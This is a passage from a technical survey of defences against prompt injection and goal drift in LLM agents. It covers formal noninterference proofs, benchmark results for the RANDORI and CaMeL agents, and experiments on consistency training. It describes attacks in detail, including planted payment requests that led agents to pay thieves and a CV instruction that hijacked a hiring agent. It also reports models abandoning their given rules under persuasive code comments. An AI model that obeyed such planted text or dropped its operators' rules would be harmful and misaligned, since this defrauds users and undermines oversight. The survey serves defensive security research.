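If 10% of runs fail to finish with email A and 20% with email C, the bound is 15%. The table's figures meet this bound exactly because the probabilities of the two plans differ by 20 and 10 percentage points between the emails, and half the total is 15. The bound holds because $|a-b|$ equals twice the larger number minus the sum of the two. Summed over all results, twice the larger numbers come to at most 2, and subtracting 0.9 and 0.8 leaves at most 0.3, half of which is 0.15.

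The figure of 15% is a kind of average, and a single plan can become less likely by more than that, as the first one did. The definition also limits how much more likely an email can make other results, which bears more directly on an agent's goal. The distribution for email A already accounts for 90% of $\omega$, so email C can make other results at most 10 points more likely in total. If the assistant always finishes when it reads ordinary email, no email can make any plan more likely than it already was, and a stranger can at most stop the run.

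The guarantee is weaker for an assistant that often fails to finish. Suppose 10% of runs with email A loop forever, and with email C the same 10% finish and forward invoices to a thief. The two distributions are still compatible, because the stuck runs might also have forwarded the invoices if they had finished.

### Skipping what the observer can't see

Proving the theorem requires finding a suitable $\omega$ for every program and every pair of starting states. Garby, Gordon and Sands find it by defining a second way to run programs. Whenever the label on part of a computation becomes untrusted, the second method skips that part, puts an empty value in its place and continues.

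Take the line that asks a quarantined model for the total due. In a normal run, a malicious email could make the model return code that loops forever. The skipping version never runs that code, so it always gets past the line. The proof establishes three facts about skipping in general:

1. Each result that the observer can see is at least as likely with skipping as without it.
2. Skipping gives the same distribution for any two indistinguishable starting states, because it never uses the parts in which they differ.
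3. The probabilities with skipping add up to at most 1.

If $\omega_A$ and $\omega_C$ are the distributions with skipping for the two emails, then

$$\mu \le \omega_A = \omega_C \ge \nu,$$

so their common value is the $\omega$ that the definition requires.

The technique generalises the "stripping" in Alpízar's *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation* (2011), which worked in several cases where the usual proof method failed and covered programs that make random choices. Smith and Alpízar could cut the secret parts out of a program's text before it ran. That is impossible for an agent, because the model writes some of the code during the run. LLMbda's version, which takes 76 rules to define, therefore has to skip the secret parts as the program runs.

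### What the computer checked

Garby, Gordon and Sands wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, and the theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the model when an agent runs. A proof about CaMeL would first need a formal description of its Python code, and that description could be wrong.

Because a computer proof can't contain a real language model, the Lean version uses something like a huge lookup table instead. The interpreter looks up each response by the number of the call and the conversation so far. Garby, Gordon and Sands also proved that if each entry in the table is drawn independently according to the model's probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the distribution that the definition of noninterference uses.

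The proof therefore assumes that a response depends only on the conversation the model receives, with fixed probabilities, and that separate calls are independent. It does not require the model to resist prompt injection or follow its instructions. A model provider could break the assumption by offering a memory that carries information between conversations. An email in a quarantined conversation might then influence the planner without the interpreter detecting it.

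Some important matters lie outside the theorems:

- Someone has to label each source correctly and put the right `assert` in each tool.
- The calculus assumes that all data is already in the program. An inbox or a bank account is a value that tools read and change, so messages that arrive from outside during the run have no place in the formal description.
- The code that contacts the model over the network is not verified.

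### Endorsement and its theorem

So far the guarantee covers integrity as well as secrecy, but only for programs that never use LLMbda's `endorse` operation, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. In one example, a program uses a quarantined model to sort each incoming email under one of a few fixed tags, and puts the tag in the subject line of its reply. The tag is untrusted because it depends on the email, and the sending tool rejects untrusted subjects, so the program has to endorse the tag. With $n$ tags, the email's sender can influence at most $\log_2 n$ bits of the subject, which is 3 bits for eight tags. FIDES relies on the same reasoning when it accepts a yes-or-no answer.

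A program can enforce this limit with a wrapper that endorses a value only if it belongs to a fixed set. Oddly, the wrapper must endorse first and check afterwards:

```
w := endorse(v)
if w is in the set then return w else return v
```

If the wrapper checked the untrusted `v` first, an untrusted value would determine which branch ran, and anything the program endorsed inside that branch would remain untrusted. When the check fails, it returns the original value with its untrusted label. Garby, Gordon and Sands have not yet formally proved the $\log_2 n$ limit. The limit applies to each endorsement separately, so a program that endorsed ten such tags could let in 30 bits.

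The rule about branches stops an attacker from using `endorse` directly. If a model reads an email and writes code that endorses the email, the code runs in an untrusted context and its endorsements have no effect. But if an endorsement relabelled the email before the model read it, the generated code would run as trusted and could endorse any value. As a safeguard, Garby, Gordon and Sands describe a stricter version of `endorse` that marks each value it relabels and refuses to relabel a marked value. They have not found a general definition of robust endorsement that suits programs with random choices.

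They did prove a guarantee about secrets, which applies when the integrity and secrecy parts of each label vary independently. For an observer who sees all public values, trusted or not, the program still satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, however often it endorses and whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses. Endorsing untrusted data therefore can't leak secrets into public outputs, except through whether a run finishes.

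That exception may matter more when a program endorses data. Suppose an email contains a number, the assistant endorses it, and the program then loops forever if the user's bank balance is above that number. Someone who sees whether the run finishes learns whether the balance is above a number the sender chose. Cecchetti's *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* addresses this gap with a definition that limits an attacker's control over what a program reveals by making progress.

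For the stability of an agent's goal, the theorem about `endorse` protects the wrong side. Consider the shortest possible gullible agent:

```
plan := endorse(email)
```

The theorem holds even if a stranger writes the agent's entire plan. The stranger could make the agent pay a false bill, but not publish anything labelled secret. Once a program uses `endorse`, the theorem guarantees nothing about trusted outputs, which represent the goal.

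The proof also works with the two parts of the label exchanged. It would then show that declassifying secrets can't let untrusted text influence trusted outputs. This would be a guarantee about goals, but only for agents that never endorse anything, which excludes the invoice assistant.

### An integrity guarantee that allows for endorsement

In October 2026, *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proved an integrity theorem that does allow endorsement. The system protects an agent's long-term memory. As in FIDES, the main model receives only a name in place of untrusted text. Before the model can use a stored value, a confirmation screen shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original request.

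The theorem compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that start from the same trusted state, with the same typed inputs and the same random choices. Their untrusted contents may differ in any way. If $\mathrm{DT}$ is the full record of what the system displays and what the user decides, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is everything the main model does, then

$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2).$$

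This has the same structure as abstract noninterference, with the display as the property allowed to have an influence. If the screen shows only the amount from an invoice, the assistant must treat emails A and C alike. A second theorem states that every argument of a sensitive tool call is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Both theorems are machine-checked in Lean.

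Under the theorems, the whole risk lies in what the user approves on the confirmation screen. If the screen shows the instruction in email C and the user approves it, the behaviour may change and the guarantee still holds. Jiang and colleagues note that trust here records where a value came from and who authorised it, and that a trusted value may be false. An approval covers a value and a tool but no particular purpose or date, so a supplier's account number that the user approves for one payment is also acceptable for later payments.

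A language model can replace the user as the verifier. Jiang and colleagues tested small models in this role on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that plant text in one session to use it in another, and observed no successful attacks. But a verifier that reads the text it is judging can't guarantee robust endorsement, so the proofs then depend on the verifier's decision, which they don't cover.

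### The RANDORI agent

Garby, Gordon and Sands wrote an agent called RANDORI in LLMbda to find out whether agents written in it can still do useful work. Like CaMeL, RANDORI plans before it reads the user's data. Plans written by a model often contain errors, so the agent needs to test and correct them. If it tested them on the user's real data, an error message could put a stranger's text into the planner's conversation, which would make every later plan untrusted.

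RANDORI avoids this by testing plans on invented bank records, where payments have no effect and every file contains the same placeholder text. When a plan works, or the retries run out, the planner writes a final version, and only this version accesses the real account. The planner may put `endorse` in the plan, but it must choose what to endorse before it has seen any of the data.

They tested RANDORI on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models and reran CaMeL with two of those models. Each agent attempted each of the 16 tasks three times. The figures below are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

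| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 75.0% ± 20.0 | 64.6% ± 22.0 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 54.2% ± 23.3 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% ± 23.4 | Not tested | 70.8% ± 21.4 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% ± 26.6 | Not tested | 37.5% ± 26.6 |

RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Without endorsement, RANDORI's completion rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points, because three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents.

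With only 16 tasks, these comparisons are rough. For GPT-5.2, the interval for RANDORI runs from about 56% to 94%, and the one for CaMeL with policies from about 11% to 64%, so even the largest gap in the table is uncertain. RANDORI also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, in a slightly looser form, which probably explains part of its advantage. RANDORI's instructions include fourteen rules about pitfalls that came up during development, some of them specific to these bank records. But its plans must be in a language that no model saw in training, while CaMeL's are in familiar Python. Results might differ considerably on AgentDojo's office, travel and Slack tasks.

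The security test combined each task with nine attacks, for a total of 144 pairs. Running each pair three times with each of three models gave 1,296 runs of RANDORI with endorsement. Two attacks succeeded in these runs, and none succeeded without endorsement.

The total makes the result look stronger than it is. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool that a sensible plan for the user's task would never call, so planning before reading is normally enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels. Repeated runs of a pair are not independent evidence, so even a perfect record on those 47 is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%. With its policies off, CaMeL did almost as well as RANDORI, with 5 successful attacks in 622 finished runs, and it had none in 588 with its policies on.

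Two of those five successes are a problem for treating the plan as the agent's goal. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a small interpreter, a loop that would read each instruction in the file and call whichever tool it required. This plan was fixed before the agent opened the file, so no stranger influenced it, and comparing plans between runs would have shown no difference, but whoever wrote the file could still make the agent use any tool the interpreter could call.

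Both successful attacks on RANDORI were runs of the same case with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a bill from a text file and pay it, but the attacker had replaced the bill with a different payment request. RANDORI's planner decided to endorse the file's contents before seeing them, based only on the user's instruction, as robust endorsement requires. The agent then paid the attacker. The CaMeL paper had reported the same case in its own evaluation and excluded it from the threats that CaMeL is meant to stop. A rule against endorsing anything from a file would have prevented the theft, but it would also have blocked every genuine payment of this kind. The agent would have had to read the request and judge whether it was suspicious in order to pay the real bill and refuse the false one.

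## 2025 and 2026: separating legitimate influence from manipulation

An agent that pays bills from a file has to read each bill and judge whether it is genuine. A label can show that a stranger wrote the file, but it can't determine what the agent should conclude from the contents. Similarly, agents that review papers, compare products or summarise the news can't do their jobs unless the text affects their decisions, and whoever wrote the text may have an interest in those decisions.

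### Four kinds of integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that engineers keep adding defences to agents without defining what a secure agent is. They base their definition on compiler correctness. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a correct one preserves the meaning of the source code. CompCert, a C compiler, has been proved to do this. An agent translates a user's request into tool calls, so it should preserve what the user meant. Qu and colleagues call this intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four properties.

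| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | A tool does only what its description declares | An image generator also sends the user's login keys to a remote server |
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | An agent that should summarise an email forwards files because the email asks for them |
| Data flow integrity | Data goes only where its source permits | A report to a teammate includes passwords from a settings file |
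| Judgement integrity | Untrusted text does not distort the agent's decisions | A reviewing agent favours a paper that praises itself |

CaMeL and FIDES assume tool integrity. That is risky for agents such as OpenClaw, whose users install add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 42,447 add-ons. They also cite a campaign in which attackers planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons.

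Qu and colleagues graded eleven defences on the four properties by examining their designs, and found that none fully covers all four. CaMeL came closest, with full marks for instruction and data flow integrity and none for the other two. Three defences built for OpenClaw partly cover all four, mostly through filters and rules that an attacker might get around. No defence guarantees judgement integrity. They consider it the hardest of the four because a judgement has to draw on the evidence, so a program can't keep it apart from untrusted text as it can a tool call or an argument.

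They also argue that the four properties are sufficient together, because at each step an agent is reasoning, constructing a tool call or running a tool, and the properties protect all three from attackers. This guarantee is weaker than the comparison with compilers suggests, because CompCert's proof also rules out the compiler's own mistakes. An agent that misread 400 euros as 4,000 without being attacked could still have all four properties.

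### Judgement integrity as an equation

Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the untrusted document and $J(q,d)$ the agent's decision, such as a review score. Let $\delta$ be content that somebody adds to the document. Judgement integrity requires

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

for every task-irrelevant $\delta$, meaning one that doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Qu and colleagues give the example of a paper with an added sentence claiming that leading experts consider it the best in its field. The sentence doesn't change the paper's technical contribution, so it must not change the score.

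If $g(q,d)$ is the right answer, the requirement becomes

$$g(q, d \oplus \delta) = g(q, d) \implies J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d).$$

This is a form of abstract noninterference in which the right answer is the property allowed to influence the agent's decision. If we knew the right answer, we could compare the decision with it directly, so the definition is useful when we don't know the answer but can still tell that an alteration is irrelevant. For example, boasting doesn't improve a paper, however good or bad the paper is, so a tester can add boasts to a thousand papers and look for changed scores without reviewing any of them.

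Like noninterference, the equation does not require the scores to be right, so a reviewer that accepts every paper satisfies it.

Relevance also depends on the request. The sentence about leading experts is irrelevant to a paper's technical merit, but if true, it matters to a user who asks which papers the field admires. Even an attempted manipulation can be relevant. The instruction in email C doesn't change what the user owes, but it might mean that the email didn't come from the supplier. An assistant that held back the payment out of suspicion would violate the equation if the right answer is "pay", but satisfy it if the right answer is "check with the supplier first".

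The problem is worse when the text contains a claim that the agent can't verify from the text alone. Suppose the agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. The agent should use the new account if the claim is true, but ignore the email if a thief wrote it. The wording could be identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the text can handle both correctly. The agent needs other evidence, such as a valid digital signature or a call to a phone number it already had.

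Evidence can also mislead even when every word is true. Suppose a researcher runs twenty experiments on a treatment that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed. The chance of at least one apparent success is about 64%. If exactly one appears to succeed, the researcher can write an accurate paper about it without mentioning the other nineteen. Nobody has added anything to the paper, so the equation doesn't directly apply.

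Extending the specification to omissions doesn't help much. Suppose a paper reports one successful experiment on a treatment and leaves out the failed ones. If the right answer is whatever a correct reasoner would conclude from the paper alone, the omission changes the right answer, and the agent may accept the paper. If the right answer depends on whether the treatment works, the agent must give the shortened paper the same low score as the full one. It would then also have to reject an identical paper by an honest researcher who ran only one experiment, on a treatment that works.

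Qu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that judgement integrity is too vague. They reply that it is harder to formalise than the other properties, and that naming it at least exposes a gap in existing defences. Their reply seems fair for boasts and hidden instructions, but the definition doesn't yet specify what the agent should do about selective evidence.

### Judging an instruction by its result

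Siu and colleagues, whose framework Qu and colleagues extend, try to separate legitimate instructions from attacks by looking at the resulting action. When a user asks an agent to follow a recipe, "bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the user's objective. "Email all data" does not serve it. Their condition on sources therefore accepts an instruction if

$$\text{its source is authenticated} \quad \text{or} \quad H_a = 1,$$

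where $H_a$ is 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 otherwise.

In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, an agent ordering ingredients reads "use payment method ending in 9876" on the recipe page and obeys. They count this as a violation because only the user should choose the card. But they also say that the purchase serves the objective, which means $H_a = 1$, so the condition accepts it. The condition can never exclude an action by itself, because their full definition of security already requires $H_a = 1$ for every action. Separating legitimate influence from manipulation is therefore left entirely to the oracle function that decides whether an action serves the user.

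### Noninterference with permitted leakage

A more modest approach is to name one forbidden result and limit how much an attacker can raise its probability. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define noninterference with permitted leakage in this way. Their definition has three ingredients:

- a predicate $\mathrm{Bad}$, which is 1 if the agent's output is forbidden and 0 otherwise
- a leakage function $L$, which extracts the part of the untrusted text that the agent may use
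- a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Let $O$ be a text that an attacker chose, $O_0$ a harmless text, and $Y$ the agent's output. With the trusted instructions fixed, the definition requires

$$\big|\Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y)=1 \mid O] - \Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y)=1 \mid O_0]\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } L(O) = L(O_0).$$

This must hold for every attacker with realistic computing power. It resembles abstract noninterference but adds a tolerance to allow for models that choose at random.

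For the invoice assistant, $L$ could be the amount on the invoice and $\mathrm{Bad}$ could be "forwards an invoice". Emails A and C are both for 400 euros. If the assistant never forwards an invoice after reading A, it may forward one at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time after reading C. Even a tolerance of 1% could give a thief who sends 100 such emails a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the runs are independent.

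The designer, rather than an imaginary correct reasoner, decides what counts as relevant and what counts as bad. This makes the definition easy to apply to forwarding. It is less useful for a paper review, where $L$ would have to extract the technical content and $\mathrm{Bad}$ would have to recognise an undeserved acceptance.

### What 576 runs showed

Alpay and Alpay tested three kinds of attack on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In the first, a document to be summarised ends with an instruction to print a code word. In the second, a search for one customer's records also returns another customer's secret passphrase, with a request to reveal it. In the third, a tool's result contains an instruction to use a forbidden tool. Each of the 24 attacks had a harmless counterpart, and they ran all 48 texts on both models with six defences.

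The table below shows the number of successful attacks, calculated from their success rates. The last column is the share of attacks in which the defence removed the secret, code word or tool name before the model could read it. Alpay and Alpay call this closing the channel.

| Defence | Code word (of 16) | Secret (of 16) | Forbidden tool (of 16) | Total (of 48) | Channel closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
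| None | 0 | 3 | 15 | 18 | 0% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 | 21 | 0% |
| Removing other customers' records | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 33% |
| Removing forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 33% |
| Filtering suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 54% |
| Combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Marking untrusted text as data made the models somewhat less likely to choose a forbidden tool but more likely to reveal the secret. With so few runs, the overall rise from 18 to 21 successes means little. The more useful finding is that the defences worked where they removed the dangerous string. Markers leave the string in the prompt and rely on the model to treat it as data. An engineer can confirm that a string is missing from a prompt without knowing how the model works.

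Alpay and Alpay turn this into a bound. Suppose a defence leaves the channel open with probability $q$, the model invents the forbidden string with probability at most $\delta$ when the channel is closed, and a final check misses at most a fraction $r$ of forbidden tool calls. The probability that the agent carries out a forbidden call is then at most

$$r\,\big(q + (1-q)\,\delta\big).$$

If $q$ is 10%, $\delta$ is zero and $r$ is 5%, the bound is 0.5%. This bound holds only if the check is equally reliable against calls that attackers choose.

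The perfect score for the combination is partly a result of the test's design. The defence deletes the same string that the scoring program looks for, so the model could fail only by inventing it. A model would also pass if it spelled the passphrase backwards or described a forbidden action in its own words. Alpay and Alpay accept that a successful attack proves a violation, while a failed one shows only that this string didn't appear. The benchmark doesn't test judgement integrity, because a biased paper review contains no telltale string.

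### Pressure without instructions

Experiments on goal drift measure what an agent does with money or code, so they don't need a secret string. Arike and colleagues averaged their drift scores over 20 pairs of stock-trading simulations. One simulation in each pair included messages that pushed against the agent's goal, and the other didn't. The score can't be negative, so an agent that reacted to the messages by pursuing its goal harder would count as having no drift, even though noninterference would forbid that reaction.

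Arike and colleagues noticed that blunt demands worked less well than appeals to the values developers train into models, such as helpfulness. The sender of an email might argue, for instance, that higher profits would help pensioners. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied such appeals in programming. The researchers gave three models twelve coding tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. The researchers also reversed each rule and the comments to see whether the models drifted equally in both directions.

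When the rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When a rule required the agent to pass on users' data without anonymising it, comments about privacy raised GPT-5 mini's violation rate from zero to nearly 100%. Comments that argued against privacy or security had little effect on GPT-5 mini or Haiku 4.5, but Grok Code Fast 1 gave up a privacy rule when comments said that anonymising the data made it less useful.

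Some of this may not be manipulation. One comment was a notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem and that the legal department now forbade the use of raw user data. A careful programmer who found it would probably stop and ask, even though, according to the rule, an agreement authorised the data's use. Saebo and colleagues excluded refusals from the count, so the violations they counted are cases where the agent wrote code that broke the rule. Like the email about the supplier's new bank, the notice could be a genuine warning or the work of anyone able to edit the code.

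Menon and colleagues tested whether models that rank their instructions correctly also resist this sort of pressure. They put one goal in the system prompt and had the user directly demand the opposite. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and both had also resisted drift in other tests. Qwen3-235B did next best, but it had drifted badly after taking over from a model that had already drifted. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models usually obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several settings. We therefore can't infer much about how a model handles subtler influences from whether it passes a test with explicit instructions.

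Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from inherited drift more easily in this setting than in the stock market one, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

### Training a model to ignore cues

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts to train a model. The clean prompt is an ordinary request, and the wrapped prompt adds an irrelevant cue to the same request. The cue might be the user's opinion about the answer, or a jailbreak, which is wording meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, a 2026 paper on this method, describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, because the wording changes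 the response even though the intent stays the same.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes it more likely to give the same answer, $y$, to each wrapped prompt $x$, by reducing

$$-\sum_{x} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

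where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations. It trains them to be close to those the original model had on the clean prompt, at the tokens that come after the cue.

Both versions made models less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer. BCT was much better against jailbreaks. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, it reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely looked harmful. Averaged over two test sets for each measure, the results were:

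| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The opinions and jailbreaks in these experiments come from the user, whereas noninterference for agents concerns text from third parties. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies the method to prompt injection, treating the injected instruction as the irrelevant cue. Both versions of the method substantially reduced successful attacks on five models, and ACT did better against attacks that adapted to the defence and differed from those in training. These tests involved single requests, not agents that use tools.

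Consistency training assumes that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues trained on harmful requests that the model had refused when no jailbreak was added, and warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

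### When the cue is right

Irpan and colleagues also worried that a model might learn to ignore too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) by giving models hints that were sometimes correct. They compared BCT and ACT with a method from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that matches attention patterns, and with the rate-matching method, which trains a model to give the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B".

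All four methods reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. To compare the two, the researchers took questions that a model got wrong unaided and added a hint at either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. Training greatly reduced both figures, and for each method the two reductions differed by at most seven percentage points.

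Gupta and colleagues want a selective model that follows correct hints and resists wrong ones. Judgement integrity would forbid this, because a hint doesn't change the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Even a correct hint is therefore task-irrelevant, and a model that answers wrongly without it must also answer wrongly with it. Under the equation, an improvement is a violation if it came from an irrelevant source, so by that standard the training worked as intended.

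But a hint may be relevant to someone who doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each, and a user then says that the answer is B. By Bayes' rule, how much the model should change these probabilities depends on how often such users are right (assuming their wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other answers).

| How often such users are right | Probability of A after the hint | Probability of B after the hint |
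|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19% | 75% |
| 20% | 63% | 16% |

A model should switch to B when users are reliable and treat the hint as slight evidence against B when they aren't. In the training data, the hints were correct only about 20% of the time, so learning to ignore them was reasonable. The hint has the same wording in both rows, so the wording alone can't determine how much weight it deserves. That requires information about who wrote it, which a label could record. An attacker is worse than an unreliable user because an attacker can choose when to mislead.

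Gupta and colleagues tested two variants of BCT meant to teach models this distinction. One adjusted the training answers as if hints were correct with a fixed probability, and the other used the known correct answers. Both preserved more of the influence of correct hints but removed less of the influence of wrong ones, so neither made the models selective. Reinforcement learning may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wang and others in which half the hints were correct and models were rewarded only for correct answers. Those models still performed well when the hint was right.

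### Passing a test of pairs

Each pair in these tests and training sets is a sample of the two-run property in which only the untrusted text changes. Using one clean prompt as the reference for many wrapped ones is sound for the same reason that Goguen and Meseguer could compare each history with its shortened version.

The tests can't cover every text. If 300 randomly chosen pairs all agree, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of pairs from the same source disagree, but an attacker doesn't have to choose from that source. For example, Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. On test questions with the hint in the same place, every method removed at least 80% of the influence of wrong hints. When the hint came after the answer options, ACT and the attention method removed only 14% to 28%, a failure that testing only the first position would have missed.

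Training on more positions helped but did not prove noninterference. Llama became more resistant to hints at the end of the prompt, but its resistance to hints at the beginning fell by half. A low average failure rate also does not establish noninterference, because a single failure refutes it. The 2.9% of jailbreaks that still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash amount to about 31 of the 1,068 prompts in the test.

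### Drift without an attacker

An agent can lose its goal even if nobody tries to change it. Another of Arike and colleagues' experiments included no hostile messages. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then switch to reducing emissions. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, continuing to buy polluting stocks or failing to sell those they already had. GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched almost perfectly after 64 steps, which took more than 90,000 tokens.

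Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by replacing the first phase with other text. A long filler message of one repeated token caused little drift. Replacing the agent's own earlier responses with random strings caused more, which suggests that the models tend to continue patterns in their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

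Noninterference does not forbid this kind of drift, because changing a stranger's text would not affect the drift. Saebo and colleagues ran each rule with and without the comments that argued against it, which makes it possible to separate the two problems.

| With the comments | Without the comments | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | The comments had an influence, and it did harm |
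| Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | The comments had an influence, but it helped |
| Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | No sign of influence, though the agent failed |
| Follows the rule | Follows the rule | No sign of influence |

Because the models' outputs are random, the comparison is between rates over many runs. Some agents failed even without the comments. When a rule required passwords in the code, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often as the tasks went on. A second model, acting as a judge, found no evidence that they had planned to break it, so they may simply have failed to follow it.

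Interference can occur even without an attacker. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that adds a frying pan to the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand. They call this task drift because no outside source commanded the purchase. But if the assistant would not have bought the pan after reading the recipe without the recommendation, then untrusted text changed its behavior, and it would fail a two-run test that protected purchases.

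Whether inherited drift violates noninterference depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, newer models took over a simulation from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted under pressure from hostile messages. If we treat the record of GPT-4o-mini's actions as trusted input, a newer model that continues in the same direction may satisfy noninterference. If we treat both models as one system, the hostile messages may have changed that system's goal through GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. Labelling the messages as untrusted, and extending that label to everything GPT-4o-mini did afterwards, would preserve the record of their influence.

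Menon and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which a goal persists when it should change. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Hostile messages also argued for profit during the second phase, so they may have been partly responsible. But an agent that ignored the new system prompt, whatever the messages said, would satisfy noninterference.

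## June to November 2026: influence inside the model and limits on proof

Running an agent many times with and without a stranger's text can show that the text influenced it, but not which words did. Labels don't show this either, because everything a model writes after reading a stranger's email is labeled untrusted, however little the email mattered. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model instead. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, estimates how many bits each stretch of input contributes to a piece of output, such as the recipient of a payment.

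### From a small change to a number of bits

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The method takes a span of the input, such as one sentence in an email, and works out how the output would respond to tiny changes in these numbers:

1. Add a random amount to every number in the span's embeddings, drawn from a bell curve with variance $\tau$. Leave the rest of the input alone.
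2. Follow the change through the network to the probabilities of the next token. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) gives the result.
3. Weight the change by how much it would alter the token that the model draws. If the model is already nearly certain of one token, even a large push may make no visible difference.
4. Replace the model with a Gaussian channel, a simpler system that responds to small changes in the same way. It multiplies the random amounts by a fixed matrix $A$ and adds noise with variance 1.

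The mutual information between the random amounts and the channel's output has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\left(I + \tau A^\top A\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\det$ is the determinant. Suppose the span consists of a single number, the matrix is just a gain of 3, and the random amount and the noise both have variance 1. The determinant is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, so the flow is half of $\log_2 10$, or about 1.66 bits. With more numbers, the formula adds up one such term for each independent direction in which the span can push the output. Štorek and colleagues call the result a capacity, but it is the mutual information for one fixed distribution of changes. It is not the maximum over all distributions, which is what measures an attacker's influence.

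These bits don't translate directly into choices. Suppose the model is about to write "pay" or "hold", each with a probability of 50%. A choice between two tokens can't carry more than 1 bit, so 1.66 is an overestimate. Now suppose the model is 99% certain of "pay" and the span shifts the odds as strongly as before. Step 3 then reduces the flow to about 0.22 bits, so a very persuasive instruction could score lower than one that leaves the model undecided. Comparing spans of the same input largely avoids this problem, because they all have the same weighting.

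### A large flow need not be harmful

Štorek and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that screens job applicants. The system prompt requires five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript but also contains an instruction to recommend the applicant regardless of the criteria, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it.

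| Part of the input | Estimated flow into the recommendation |
|---|---|
| The planted instruction | 82 bits |
| The system prompt | 27 bits |
| The rest | 16 bits |

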